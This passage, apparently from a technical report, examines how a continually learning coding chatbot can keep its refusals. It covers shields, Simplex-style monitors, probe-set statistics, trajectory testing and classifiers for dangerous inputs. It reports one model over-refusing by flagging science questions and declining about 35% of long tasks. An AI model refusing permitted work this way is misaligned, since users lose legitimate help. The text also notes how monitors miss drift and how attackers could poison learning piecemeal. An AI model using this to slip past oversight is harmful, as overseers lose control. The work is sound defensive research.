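When g is 0, the model is exactly the original. *SafeRI* uses the adapter to make a model safer, and its detector turns the adapter on when a response is about to become harmful. A developer could instead put CodeBot's new lessons in the adapter and turn it off for flagged requests.

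*SafeRI*'s detector makes this decision token by token, which would weaken the guarantee for a learning system. If CodeBot's adapter generated the opening of an answer and then switched off, the frozen model would be continuing text that it might never have written, so the adapter has to be off from the first token. A similar problem arises in long conversations, where the learning copy's earlier replies become part of the frozen copy's input. Updates can therefore change which conversations the frozen copy receives, although it still gives the same response to the same conversation.

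### Shields and the Simplex architecture

Engineers have used similar arrangements for learning systems. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, describe a shield, a program that blocks unsafe actions and leaves the other choices to the learner. They compute the shield in advance from a formal safety rule and a simplified model of the environment.

One example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Water flows in at up to 2 litres per second when the valve is open, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. Opening it can therefore add 6 litres before it can be closed, so the shield blocks the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Within these limits, a learning program can find the schedule that uses the least energy.

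If the learner picks actions at random, the shield can set the probabilities of unsafe actions to zero and rescale the rest, as in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022). Suppose a Frozen Lake player with a hole to its right goes right with probability 60%, up with 20%, down with 15% and left with 5%. After shielding, it goes up with probability 50%, down with 37.5% and left with 12.5%. If no action is safe, a default policy takes over.

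The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and his colleagues developed for control systems, adds a trusted backup. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a slow sorting program that has been formally verified and a fast one that is too complicated to verify. The system lets the fast program rearrange a list, but not add, delete or alter any items, and then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, even if someone replaces the fast program with a different one.

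Simplex is very close to what CodeBot's developer wants. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) traces it back to the problem of testing new controllers and updating control software while a system is running. A vehicle's monitor often can't determine whether a command is correct, but it can check whether the backup could still prevent an accident afterwards. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a rover whose backup brakes as hard as it can. At speed v and maximum deceleration a, the rover needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 4 metres per second and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, that is 4 metres. A neural network steers until its next command would leave the rover with less than its stopping distance. The Boeing 777 works on a related principle. Its main flight controller is meant to stay within the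 limits that a simpler one, based on the older 747's, could handle.

Routing gives CodeBot the same three parts: a learner, a backup and a monitor that chooses between them. For a chatbot, the monitor is harder to build than the backup. The backup can always give a fixed refusal, but no quick check can tell whether a program is malware the way a computer can check whether a list is in order. An aircraft has the opposite problem, because its monitor can rely on physics but its backup must always be able to land the plane. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to prove the backup safe in advance by checking its commands as the system runs, but for a chatbot this solves only the easier half of the problem.

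A shield also depends on its model of the world. Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a shield can keep a drone out of every state marked "collision" but cannot guarantee that the drone's camera has recognised an obstacle. Current methods can compute shields for environments with billions of states, which is far fewer than the number of possible ten-token prompts.

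Shields that tolerate some risk can also let it build up past the limit. Koenighofer and colleagues describe a case in which the rule allows at most a 10% chance of disaster over four steps, so the program may take a certain risky action only once. At each step, their type of shield checks whether the program could still meet the limit by acting safely from then on. It always could, so the shield can allow the risky action all four times. The same problem arises when a developer compares each update of CodeBot only with the previous version, because each comparison ignores what earlier comparisons allowed.

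*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes Simplex for vehicles and robots that use large AI models. The models help build an explicit description of the surroundings, such as which objects are where, instead of controlling the machine directly. Other software can then check plans against that description. Some of CodeBot's actions have a similarly explicit description, though its conversations don't. If CodeBot can delete files or install packages, a shield can check those commands against a written rule much more easily than it can judge a page of code.

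### What a shield can hide

Anisimov and colleagues object that a shield may hide catastrophic forgetting instead of preventing it. The whole system stays safe, but the learner inside it may no longer avoid danger by itself, and nobody finds out while the shield is working.

A shield's effect depends partly on how the learner is trained. When the shield replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, the training algorithm needs a reward for the learner's original choice. Alshiekh and colleagues consider either punishing that choice or giving it the reward that the safe replacement earned. With the second option, an unsafe choice can receive a high reward, so the learner never has to learn to avoid it. They say the shield has to stay on after training in either case, because even punishment does not guarantee a safe policy.

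Phan and colleagues tested the difference on a controller that balances a pendulum upright. They trained networks with two learning algorithms for a million steps each, then started every network from the same 1,000 positions. The networks trained on the backup's replacement actions tried something unsafe in every run, while those penalised for unsafe proposals never did. The experiment shows that a shield can hide unsafe behaviour. It doesn't show how quickly a safe model would lose its safe habits behind a shield, because none of these networks was safe to begin with.

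For CodeBot, the objection applies to dangerous requests that the detector misses, since the frozen copy answers the ones it flags. In the earlier calculation, the system's compliance rate rose from 3% to 7.4% when the learning copy lost all its refusals. The learning copy would also be dangerous if someone stole its weights and ran them without the detector. A developer can look for hidden forgetting by testing the learning copy alone on requests the detector would normally flag, and can use rehearsal to maintain its refusals.

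### Choosing what the model learns from

Phan and colleagues update their network only while the backup is in control, so it learns from the situations it handled badly. They can do this because they have a simulator that shows what would have happened if the network had stayed in control. CodeBot's developer has no such simulator and would probably prefer to keep dangerous conversations out of the training data. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay about language-model agents, suggests switching off updates for chosen pairs of inputs and outputs, or withholding an update until a monitor has approved the output.

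This removes one of the strongest pressures on CodeBot. If it never learns from conversations about exploit code, users who accept a working exploit can't train it to write more. But harmless lessons can still interfere with refusals, and the antivirus correction would pass any sensible filter. The essay also warns that an attacker could supply bad examples one at a time, which makes them harder to spot than in a dataset a customer uploads all at once.

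A developer can avoid weight updates by storing lessons as readable text. According to the essay, a filter can then check the lessons the system has kept as well as the inputs it has received. These lessons can still weaken refusals, as they did in Shao and colleagues' coding agent.

A detector could flag dangerous requests so that the software leaves the notes out of the model's input. The response would then be exactly the released model's. This gives the same guarantee as routing but needs no second copy of the model or extra weights. It also has the same weakness, because the model still receives all the notes when the detector misses a request.

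The essay also says that text may not replace weight updates for the hardest tasks, such as research in mathematics or on cancer. Text files are easier to copy than weights, so harmful notes could spread from one agent to another. On balance, the essay favours readable notes and considers it "somewhat unlikely" that companies will offer the public agents with unlimited, unreadable updates.

### Testing each update

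If the weights do change, the developer needs to test each update, usually with a probe set, which is a collection of dangerous requests kept out of training. After each update, the developer runs the new version on these requests and rejects the update if too many responses fail. SafeAnchor used a similar check to decide when to repair its model.

Hoeffding's inequality, which the previous section used for certificates, also gives the size of the probe set. For a margin of ε and a chance of error β, the developer needs

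number of requests = ln(1/β) / (2ε²)

With a margin of 0.05 and 99% confidence, the developer needs 4.605/0.005, or about 921, test requests. If a new version fails 1% of these requests, the developer can be 99% confident that its failure rate on requests from the same source is at most 6%.

A 1% chance of error adds up when the model changes often. Over 1,000 updates, as many as ten of the conclusions could be wrong on average. To be 99% confident in all of them together, the developer divides β by 1,000:

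ln(1,000/0.01) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 2,303

So a thousand tests need a probe set only 2.5 times as large as one test does. At Cursor's pace of one update every five hours, a thousand tests would cover about seven months. Reducing the margin increases the probe set much more, to about 57,600 requests for a margin of 0.01. If a version passes all 2,303 requests, a calculation for that case puts its failure rate below 0.5%.

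A model can drift while still passing a test with a fixed pass mark. Suppose CodeBot may fail 1% of the requests and each update adds 0.05 percentage points to its failure rate. If it starts at zero, the first 20 updates pass, which is about four days of updates at Cursor's pace, and the 21st fails. Rejecting that update leaves CodeBot at 1%, where almost any further damage causes another rejection. To restore its refusals, the developer has to go back several versions or retrain it. It therefore helps to track the failure rate over time as well as whether each update passes.

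### Why a probe set wears out

The same 2,303 requests are enough for all 1,000 tests only if the results don't affect later updates. Rejecting failed updates breaks this condition, because update 13 starts from the new weights if update 12 passes and from the old ones if it fails. Each result can double the number of versions that might come next. A guarantee then has to cover up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible versions instead of 1,000, for which the formula gives about 140,000 requests.

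This is a worst case, and the developer can reduce the number of requests needed by limiting how much the results reveal. If most updates pass and the developer replaces the probe set after its tenth failure, there are far fewer possible histories of passes and failures, and about 11,700 requests are enough for up to 1,000 tests. Using 2,303 fresh requests for each test would avoid the problem but take 2.3 million requests in total.

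These calculations assume that the test reveals only "pass" or "fail". In practice, engineers will want to read the failed responses. If they add the requests that caused those failures to the training data, or adjust the training until the failures disappear, CodeBot may learn to refuse the probe set without becoming safer on anything else. The formula's guarantee then no longer holds. The developer can keep one probe set for diagnosing problems and another, which nobody reads, for deciding whether to release an update.

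The calculations also assume that users' dangerous requests come from the same distribution as the probe set. A new kind of jailbreak violates that assumption, no matter how large the probe set is.

### Testing where the learning leads

A good result on a probe set applies only to the version tested. Bakman and colleagues proved that two models can give identical responses and still change differently after the same update. Testing every version is also impractical if each user has a separate one. With a million users, testing each version on 2,303 requests would produce 2.3 billion responses to judge.

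In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should study how a system's behaviour develops, not just how it behaves at release. They propose sandboxes in which copies of the system learn from long series of controlled interactions. For CodeBot, one copy might spend six simulated months with ordinary programmers, another with users who argue against every refusal, and another with an attacker. The evaluators pause the learning at regular intervals to test each copy. The results show which kinds of behaviour the system can develop and how often.

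Developers can then use the records from these runs to train a monitor that predicts how the system's behaviour will change, based on the system's current state and the data it is about to learn from. If the monitor predicts a loss of refusals, a developer could stop the update without waiting for a probe set to detect the loss.

Such tests can reveal differences that ordinary tests miss, because Bakman and colleagues' theorem concerns only a model's current responses. The two versions of CodeBot with identical responses would respond differently in the sandbox once both had learned the antivirus correction. Evaluators would miss the difference if they never tried that lesson or one like it.

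Pacchiardi and colleagues see two possible obstacles to predicting behaviour this way. The learning process may be chaotic, so that tiny differences grow until forecasts fail. If each update increased the difference between two copies by 10%, the difference would be nearly seven times as large after 20 updates and 117 times as large after 50. The process may also have several stable outcomes. Every copy in the sandbox could settle into safe behaviour even though a rare series of lessons would lead to something else. A single pair of runs can demonstrate either problem, but good runs can't rule them out, however many there are.

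They suggest designing the learning process to avoid these problems. One option is an update rule that brings nearby copies closer together. If each update reduced the difference between two copies by 10%, about 12% of it would remain after 20 updates. Another option is a circuit-breaker that pauses or reverses learning when forecasts become unreliable. Nobody yet knows how well these proposals would work on a language model that updates its weights in use. Starting with systems that learn through text memory, as Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend, would at least give evaluators some evidence before weight updates become common.

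### Watching the mechanism

In an essay, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares current evaluations to a driving test for a car that rebuilds its engine afterwards. It proposes checking whether the internal mechanisms that produce refusals still exist. If researchers knew which 50 features made CodeBot refuse, they could check those after every batch of updates instead of testing a sample of the endless possible prompts. They might also get an earlier warning. When the two-weight CodeBot learned in small steps, its refusal score fell while it was still refusing.

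The tools for this do not exist yet, as the essay acknowledges, and existing research shows how a monitor could miss the loss of refusals. In Cao and colleagues' fine-tuned models, the information that a request was harmful was still present at the end of the request even when the models no longer refused. A monitor that checked only there would have missed this, so it would also have to check just before the answer.

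The essay also suggests a new evaluation whenever a model drifts more than a set distance from the version that evaluators tested. The usefulness of this limit depends on how the developer measures distance. The ordinary antivirus correction moved CodeBot's weights by about 2.8 and broke the malware refusal, while the move to (2, −3) changed them by 4 and preserved it. A limit of 3 on the change in weights would have accepted the harmful update and triggered a new evaluation for the harmless one. A limit on changes in responses would be more useful, but the developer would again have to choose which requests to test.

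### Approving changes in advance

Medical device regulators already have a procedure for software that changes after approval. In the United States, a 2022 law lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) along with a device. The FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop, test and release them, and their expected benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the device and its plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, provided it follows the plan. The guidance also covers automatic updates and updates that differ between hospitals.

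A similar plan for CodeBot might allow weekly updates about new software libraries, require each version to pass a fresh probe set, and require the company to restore the previous version after a failure. The regulator would then approve the process for changing the model instead of every resulting set of weights. But such a plan is easier to write for a program that looks for tumours in scans, because the program has a narrow intended use and doctors can say what a correct answer is. CodeBot's users can ask for almost anything, and a list of planned changes doesn't cover their side effects.

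The plan also can't replace testing after approval. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite Vokinger and colleagues, who recommended continued monitoring and standard tests for medical devices that keep learning.

### Recovering the released file

When a test finds a problem, the simplest remedy is to restore a saved copy of the weights. If the developer stores each update separately, subtracting the latest one has the same effect. Removing an older one is less reliable because later updates may have depended on it. Suppose CodeBot's antivirus correction moves its weights from (2, 1) to (0, −1), and a repair then restores the malware score to 2 by moving them to (2, −1). Subtracting only the antivirus correction gives (4, 1). The malware score is now 4, twice its original value, and CodeBot refuses the antivirus question more firmly than it did at release.

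*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to recover the released model from the updated weights themselves. The method starts with a 4-bit model, which saves memory by rounding each original weight to one of 16 codes, with a scale shared by a group of weights. Every value in a certain range, which Liu and colleagues call a cell, rounds to the same code. If neighbouring codes stand for 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, a weight stored as 0.4 can move anywhere between 0.35 and 0.45 and still round back to 0.4.

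In-cell learning writes new lessons into this gap. Training adjusts a number z for each weight, and the model runs with

weight in use = stored weight + M × tanh(z)

Here M is the available room in the cell, and the function tanh always returns a value between −1 and 1. With M at 0.05 and z at 1, the weight moves from 0.4 to about 0.438. The weight can't leave its cell however large z becomes. Rounding it with the original scale therefore recovers the released code, and deleting the file of changes restores the released model exactly. Liu and colleagues checked this on models with up to 27 billion weights, and it held except in two long runs in which a single weight out of 1.4 billion left its cell.

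On published 4-bit versions of the Qwen3 and Gemma models, the method used the gaps to teach the models 83% to 99% of a collection of new facts. But it doesn't prevent forgetting by itself. After five later updates, one model retained only 19.3% of what it had learned in the first task. Rehearsing examples from earlier tasks raised this to 84.8%.

The room also runs out as updates accumulate. In a series of updates to smaller models, Liu and colleagues estimated that the cells could absorb only about 2.3 to 3.4 times as much as the models had learned from the first task. To make more room, the developer has to round the updated weights again, which creates a new set of codes and a new released file. Removing later updates then restores the new file rather than the original, so a developer who wants the original has to keep a copy.

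Liu and colleagues combined rehearsal with a new file after every second task and taught six tasks to a model with 8 billion weights. They ran the experiment twice:

| Run | Lowest retention of any earlier task | Recall of new material, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.0% | 0.761 to 0.376 |
| 2 | 92.8% | 0.818 to 0.447 |

The model retained its earlier training well but lost about half of its ability to learn new material. Scores on three of four standard benchmarks of general ability also fell by 3.0 to 4.7 points, and the score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, fell by 13.7. Each of the two new files in this series changed about a third of the codes, so the good retention figures do not come from six updates to a single unchanged release.

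Like certified boxes, the cells limit each weight separately, but they guarantee only that the old weights can be recovered. Suppose CodeBot's two weights round back to (2, 1) whenever each is within 1.9 of its released value. An update to (0.2, −0.8) stays inside the cells, yet the disguised malware request now scores −0.44 and CodeBot complies. In a more extreme case, Liu and colleagues moved every weight of a real model back into its cell after a failed training run, and the model was still useless at predicting text.

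They therefore don't claim that the released model's validation applies to the updated one. A company that uses the method would have to rerun its safety tests after each update. If a version failed, the company could return to the exact file that evaluators had approved.

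## Ways to specify which inputs are dangerous

Every method so far needs someone to specify which inputs are dangerous. Gradient projection and certified boxes use lists of requests, SafeAdapt uses a rule, and routing to a frozen copy uses a detector. A developer can also write a policy for a model or a person to apply, or mark out a region of the learning system's internal states.

| Specification | Who supplies it | Method of judging an input | Coverage | Typical failure |
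|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of prompts | The developer, often from public datasets | Look it up | The listed prompts | A new or reworded request |
| Computable rule | An engineer who knows the environment | Calculate the answer | Every state the rule can read | Harm that no formula captures |
| Trained classifier | People or models who label examples | Compute a score | Any text | Unfamiliar topics and languages |
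| Written policy | Whoever writes the rules | Read the input against the rules | Any text the wording addresses | Misreadings and disputed cases |
| Internal region | A developer with labelled examples and access to the model | See where the model's internal state falls | Any input the model can process | A boundary that follows something other than harm |

### A list of prompts

Once a developer lists the dangerous inputs, a program can try each one and compare the system's response with the required response. Bakman and colleagues call this kind of check trivial, though in practice that is true only if the list is finite.

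SafeAnchor is a typical example of the simplest method, listing dangerous inputs. Guo, Wu and Yiu took the examples that determine its protected directions from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, and the prompts for its refusal checks from HarmBench. A list of prompts doesn't define which responses count as refusals, so they also needed a more complicated specification, the classifier Llama Guard.

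Lists of dangerous inputs also contain disputed labels. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) selected prompts from WildGuardMix, a large safety dataset, that their classifiers gave a 35% to 65% chance of being harmful. When people relabelled these prompts, the new labels matched the originals for only 72% of them. If a developer built a list from such borderline cases, more than a quarter of the labels might change with a new group of labellers.

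### A rule that a program can compute

In a grid world, a rule can generate the whole list of dangerous inputs. SafeAdapt's rule forbids any move that has a chance of ending in a hole. A four-by-four Frozen Lake board has 16 squares with four moves each, so applying the rule takes only 64 checks. On the standard board, nine moves from eight different squares are unsafe if the ice isn't slippery. If the player can also slide sideways, 25 moves are unsafe, and one square between two holes has no safe move, so SafeAdapt's guarantee would not apply.

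Anisimov and colleagues observe that engineers can often say which actions to forbid in which states without knowing exactly how the environment behaves.

The rule works in Frozen Lake because the states are few enough to list, a program can work out where each move might lead, and everyone agrees that falling into a hole is the harm to avoid. None of these conditions holds for open-ended language. The harm a piece of code does depends on how someone uses it later, which CodeBot can't observe, and no formula defines malware the way coordinates define a hole. The "any chance" standard would also be useless for text, since someone could conceivably misuse almost any answer about computer security.

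### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns from labelled examples to separate dangerous texts from harmless ones, and it gives any new text a score. The developer chooses the score above which a text counts as dangerous. A lower threshold catches more dangerous texts but also flags more harmless ones.

Recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags, so a recall of 90% means that it misses 10%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are harmful. Researchers often combine the two into one number:

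F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*HaloGuard 2.0*, a response classifier released in November 2026, has an average F1 of 83.6% on six English benchmarks. If precision and recall were equal, it would miss about one harmful response in six. A multilingual version scores 87.1% in English and averages 83.1% over 17 languages, including English.

Other classifiers' performance drops more outside English. *SingGuard* (2026) notes that they often fail to flag unsafe requests in other languages. One recent model in its comparison, YuFeng-XGuard, missed 23% of the toxic prompts in RTP-LX, a multilingual collection.

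A classifier's rate of false alarms depends heavily on its training data. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) trained the same small classifier on three different datasets and tested each version on XSTest, which includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. The three versions wrongly flagged 1.6%, 11.2% and 22.0% of the harmless questions.

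Dangerous requests are rare, so even a classifier with a low false-alarm rate can flag mostly harmless requests. Suppose one in 1,000 requests to CodeBot is dangerous, and a classifier flags 90% of the dangerous requests and 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it flags 900 dangerous ones and 9,990 harmless ones. An invariant covering everything it flags would freeze CodeBot's responses to about eleven harmless requests for every dangerous one.

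Developers can do much better on a narrow subject. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor.

Dangerous inputs are harder to specify in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders ask for similar things. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports that the model's classifiers got the highest possible score on Anthropic's own test of harmful cybersecurity requests. Anthropic had chosen a wide safety margin, and it acknowledges that the classifiers block some harmless work. On most interfaces, an older model answers the flagged requests, much as in the frozen-copy design.

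How often this happens depends on what people ask. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions with the previous model, Claude Fable 5, never switched to the older model. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that evaluators found Fable 5 refused about 35% of the long tasks that make up Agents' Last Exam. It had flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology.

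### Written policies

A developer can also write a policy that describes what is forbidden, and have a person or a language model read it alongside each input and decide whether the input violates it. The developer can then change the boundary by editing the policy, without new labels or more training. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, which presents two models for this purpose, recommends the approach for nuanced subjects, for developers with too few examples to train a classifier, and for cases where explanations matter more than speed.

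OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) reports an F1 of 82.9% for both models on a public moderation dataset. A harder internal test counted a text as correct only if the model judged it correctly under several policies at once. The larger model got 46.3% of the texts right and the smaller one 43.6%. This standard is strict, since a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies would get all five right only 47% of the time if its errors were independent. But when a dangerous set covers malware, fraud and weapons, a model also has several chances to misjudge each request. OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still be more accurate than a model that works directly from the policy.

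In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models on the rules of particular countries. They extracted safety rules from 17 regulatory sources in 13 language settings and generated texts that broke or followed each rule. The table shows recall for four of the models, with the false-alarm rate in brackets.

| Model | Plain requests | Requests with realistic local context | Responses |
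|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 30% (4%) | 16% (1%) | 3% (13%) |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 44% (6%) | 4% (0%) | 3% (0%) |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 94% (27%) | 72% (0%) | 44% (0%) |
| BabelGuard, 7B | 99% (6%) | 97% (19%) | 49% (0%) |

The bottom two models received the relevant rule with each text, while the top two applied their own fixed categories, so some of the gap reflects different definitions of harm rather than mistakes. BabelGuard, which Zhao and colleagues built, also had the advantage of training on data made in the same way. Even so, both models given the rule missed more than half of the violations in responses. Zhao and colleagues say that judging texts under a regulatory system without earlier exposure to it remains an open problem.

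A policy that is easy to edit makes an invariant harder to maintain. Each edit changes the set of dangerous inputs, so responses that earlier updates were allowed to change may now need protection. Updating the model that applies the policy can also change the set, even if the policy's wording stays the same.

### How far people agree

Classifiers and policies both rest on human judgement, and people disagree about what is harmful. Two labellers can agree often just because most requests are harmless, so researchers report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

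kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people each marked a random 10% of requests as harmful, they would agree on 82% of them. An observed agreement of 92% would then give a kappa of 0.10/0.18, or 0.56.

Agreement between annotators varies with the material. In *SalamahBench* (2026), two annotators agreed on 94.4% of 500 Arabic prompts, with a kappa of 0.82. On the difficult prompts that Ferrao and colleagues selected, kappa was 0.55. Kappa averaged 0.31 in *DisaBench* (2026), which covers harms to disabled people, and the labellers disagreed on 27.2% of the 525 responses. They agreed most about physical harm and stereotyping and least about pity. When they rated prompts, each labeller gave the highest ratings to categories that matched their own experience of disability.

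People can agree on most labels and still differ in how readily they call something harmful. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people agreed on 92.6% of exchanges, but one marked 161 as harmful and the other marked 103. A developer who relied on the second person's labels would get a set of dangerous exchanges more than a third smaller than the first person's.

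The same paper shows that judging the prompt and judging the whole exchange give different answers. Of its 6,000 prompts, 53% were labeled malicious, but only 509 made at least one of seven models fail, and 18 made all seven fail. Malicious prompts that caused no failures still belong in a dangerous set, because an invariant is meant to protect the good responses that a model already gives.

### A region inside the model

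Before it answers, a language model turns a request into hidden states, and a developer can define the dangerous set as a region of these. The usual tool is a linear probe:

probability of harm = σ(v · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, training on labelled examples sets v and b, and σ converts the result into a value between 0 and 1. Every request on one side of a flat boundary counts as dangerous, including requests that nobody has written yet. The model has already computed h, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes were about as robust as small separate classifiers and combining the two worked better than either alone. In Claude Fable 5.1, a probe screens all traffic for cybersecurity, and a separate model examines whatever the probe flags.

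A probe trained to detect harmful requests may learn something other than harm. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) investigated why probes did poorly on requests unlike their training examples. Simple methods based on short sequences of words performed about as well as the probes, and experiments with controlled wording showed that the probes had learned trigger words and instruction patterns.

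The same danger can also appear in different parts of the space. *UniGuard* (2026) compared different forms of the same safety case, such as a user's request and a record of an agent's actions. In a classifier given ordinary training, an example's closest match came from the same case only 18% of the time. A region drawn around harmful requests may therefore miss the corresponding actions.

Updates can move internal states across the boundary of any detector that reads them, so the developer has to freeze the layers below the probe. With those layers frozen, interval bounds could in principle prove that the later layers refuse at every point in the dangerous region, and therefore refuse every request that falls inside it, whether or not the developer listed it. But the later layers of a transformer use the hidden states of all the tokens, so the region would have to cover all of those states,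 and the bounds would probably be very loose.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes GRAM, a method that isolates dangerous knowledge, so its protection doesn't depend on recognising dangerous requests. When the model trains on text from a labelled category, such as virology, only a separate group of neurons can learn from it. In models with up to 5 billion weights, deleting that group later removes the capability about as well as leaving the text out of training. Someone still has to label the training text, and some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate. That is probably true of malware, since CodeBot would mostly need ordinary programming knowledge to write it.

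### How many tests it takes

Nobody can test every possible request, so the developer has to rely on a sample. If a model fails on a share p of requests, the chance that n independent tests find no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 99% confident that the failure rate is below p, the developer needs enough tests to bring this chance down to 1%:

n = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 4.6 / p

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, with no failures |
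|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 4.6 million |

If one test fails, the number of tests needed rises from 4.6 million to about 6.6 million. At Cursor's pace of one update every five hours, running 4.6 million tests on each version would mean generating and judging 256 responses per second without a break.

Errors in judging the responses matter at this scale. If the judge misses a fifth of the failures, the developer needs about 5.8 million tests. If it wrongly reports one safe response in 1,000 as a failure, 4.6 million tests produce about 4,600 false reports for people to check.

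The tests also have to be independent. A developer could write 4,600 requests and have a model reword each one 1,000 times. But if all versions of a request succeed or fail together, this amounts to only 4,600 tests, which is about enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

A clean result limits the average failure rate for requests drawn in the same way as the sample, but it doesn't show that any particular untested request is safe. Suppose CodeBot has stopped refusing requests about one obscure subject, which make up one in ten million requests in the test distribution. There is a 63% chance that 4.6 million tests include none of these requests, in which case CodeBot passes. The conclusion that it fails on fewer than one in a million requests is then correct for the test distribution. But if 1% of attackers' requests are about that subject, CodeBot fails on that 1%, which is 100,000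 times its failure rate in the test distribution.

The sample therefore has to come from the distribution that matters, and for refusals that includes whatever malicious users will ask after release.

### Protection beyond the list

The statistics don't cover kinds of request missing from the sample. Protection may still extend to them if the model treats them like the listed ones, but only experiments can show whether the protection extends that far.

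Protecting responses to some dangerous requests can also protect responses to similar ones. In Alssum and colleagues' tests, rehearsing 50 stored examples protected refusals of many other requests. SafeAnchor derived its protected directions from BeaverTails, and the model kept most of its safety score on other datasets, though these overlap with BeaverTails in the kinds of harm they include. Even a closely related request can lose its protection, as the disguised malware request did in the two-weight example.

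Leaving a whole category of harm out of training is a stricter test. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* removed four randomly chosen topics from a classifier's training data and measured the classifier's F1 on those topics.

| Topic | Topic included in training | Topic left out |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7% | 100.0% |
| Disinformation | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9% | 88.9% |
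| Copyright violations | 87.3% | 62.2% |

The paper concludes that the classifier had learned general signs of danger, and the results for violence, disinformation and fraud support this. Copyright may be different because a request to reproduce a protected text looks much like an ordinary writing request. The developer cannot know whether an unanticipated danger will be as easy to recognise as violence or as hard as copyright. The experiment also covers only four topics and one small classifier.

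Accuracy also falls when the requests come from a different source. A larger version of the same classifier, trained on the AEGIS 2.0 dataset, scored 87.5% on new examples from that dataset but 70.0% on ToxicChat, a collection of real users' messages to chatbots. *Poly-Guard* (2025) also found large gaps between topics. On texts based on Instagram's rules, classifiers had an average F1 of 71.5% for hate speech but only 27.3% for identity misrepresentation, which suggests that their developers had paid much less attention to misrepresentation.

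All these experiments measure whether a classifier recognises an unfamiliar danger, not whether a model keeps refusing it while its weights change. To test that, a developer could leave fraud out of the stored examples, update the model many times, and count how many fraud requests it still refuses. According to the interference formula, the result would depend on how much the gradients for fraud requests overlap with those for the stored examples and for the new lessons.

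## Why danger is hard to define in advance

A specification can fail even if CodeBot's detector applies it perfectly. The developer has to decide which requests are dangerous before anyone uses the system, and some of what makes a request dangerous isn't in the request.

### The same words from different people

Suppose two people use the same words to ask CodeBot for code that demonstrates a known flaw in a company's login page. One tests security for that company and needs to persuade her manager to fix the flaw. The other wants to break in. CodeBot receives the same input x from both, so it can only treat them alike.

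The developer therefore has to decide for everyone who sends that request. Suppose a share p of them are attackers, each honest user gains B from a useful answer, and each attacker does harm H with it. Answering does more good than harm if

(1 − p) × B > p × H

If one user in 100 is an attacker, a request is safe to answer as long as the harm is less than 99 times the benefit. That may well be true of a login flaw with a patch available, but not of a way to make a virus more contagious. Safety also depends on the share of attackers, p, so a request could be safe to answer while CodeBot serves only a security firm's staff and dangerous once the public can use it.

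Whether something is dangerous sometimes depends on the surrounding conversation. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one coworker sharing information with another. This is fine for routine coordination, but not if the information concerns a client's insurance and the recipient has no clear need to know it.

Anything CodeBot remembers about a user is also part of the input. A note from March that a user tests security for a bank makes her request for exploit code in June look legitimate, whether or not the note is true. If each of 20 such notes may be present or absent, a single listed request has 2²⁰ versions, about a million. Realistic memories are also hard to build for a test. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that evaluators might invent a memory as large as a real one but would struggle to reproduce the chains of cause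 and effect that develop over months of use.

A developer can partly avoid this problem by checking who users are outside the conversation and giving verified users different access. GRAM, the method that confines dangerous knowledge to removable neurons, could do this with one model. In Anthropic's experiments, a single training run with four removable groups produced 16 configurations. A vetted biosecurity laboratory could use a version with the virology group left in, while everyone else used one without it. Each configuration would need its own invariant, because the right response to a virology question differs between them. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its products. Verification also lowers p but not to zero, because a vetted firm can still have a dishonest employee or a stolen password.

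### Harm in harmless steps

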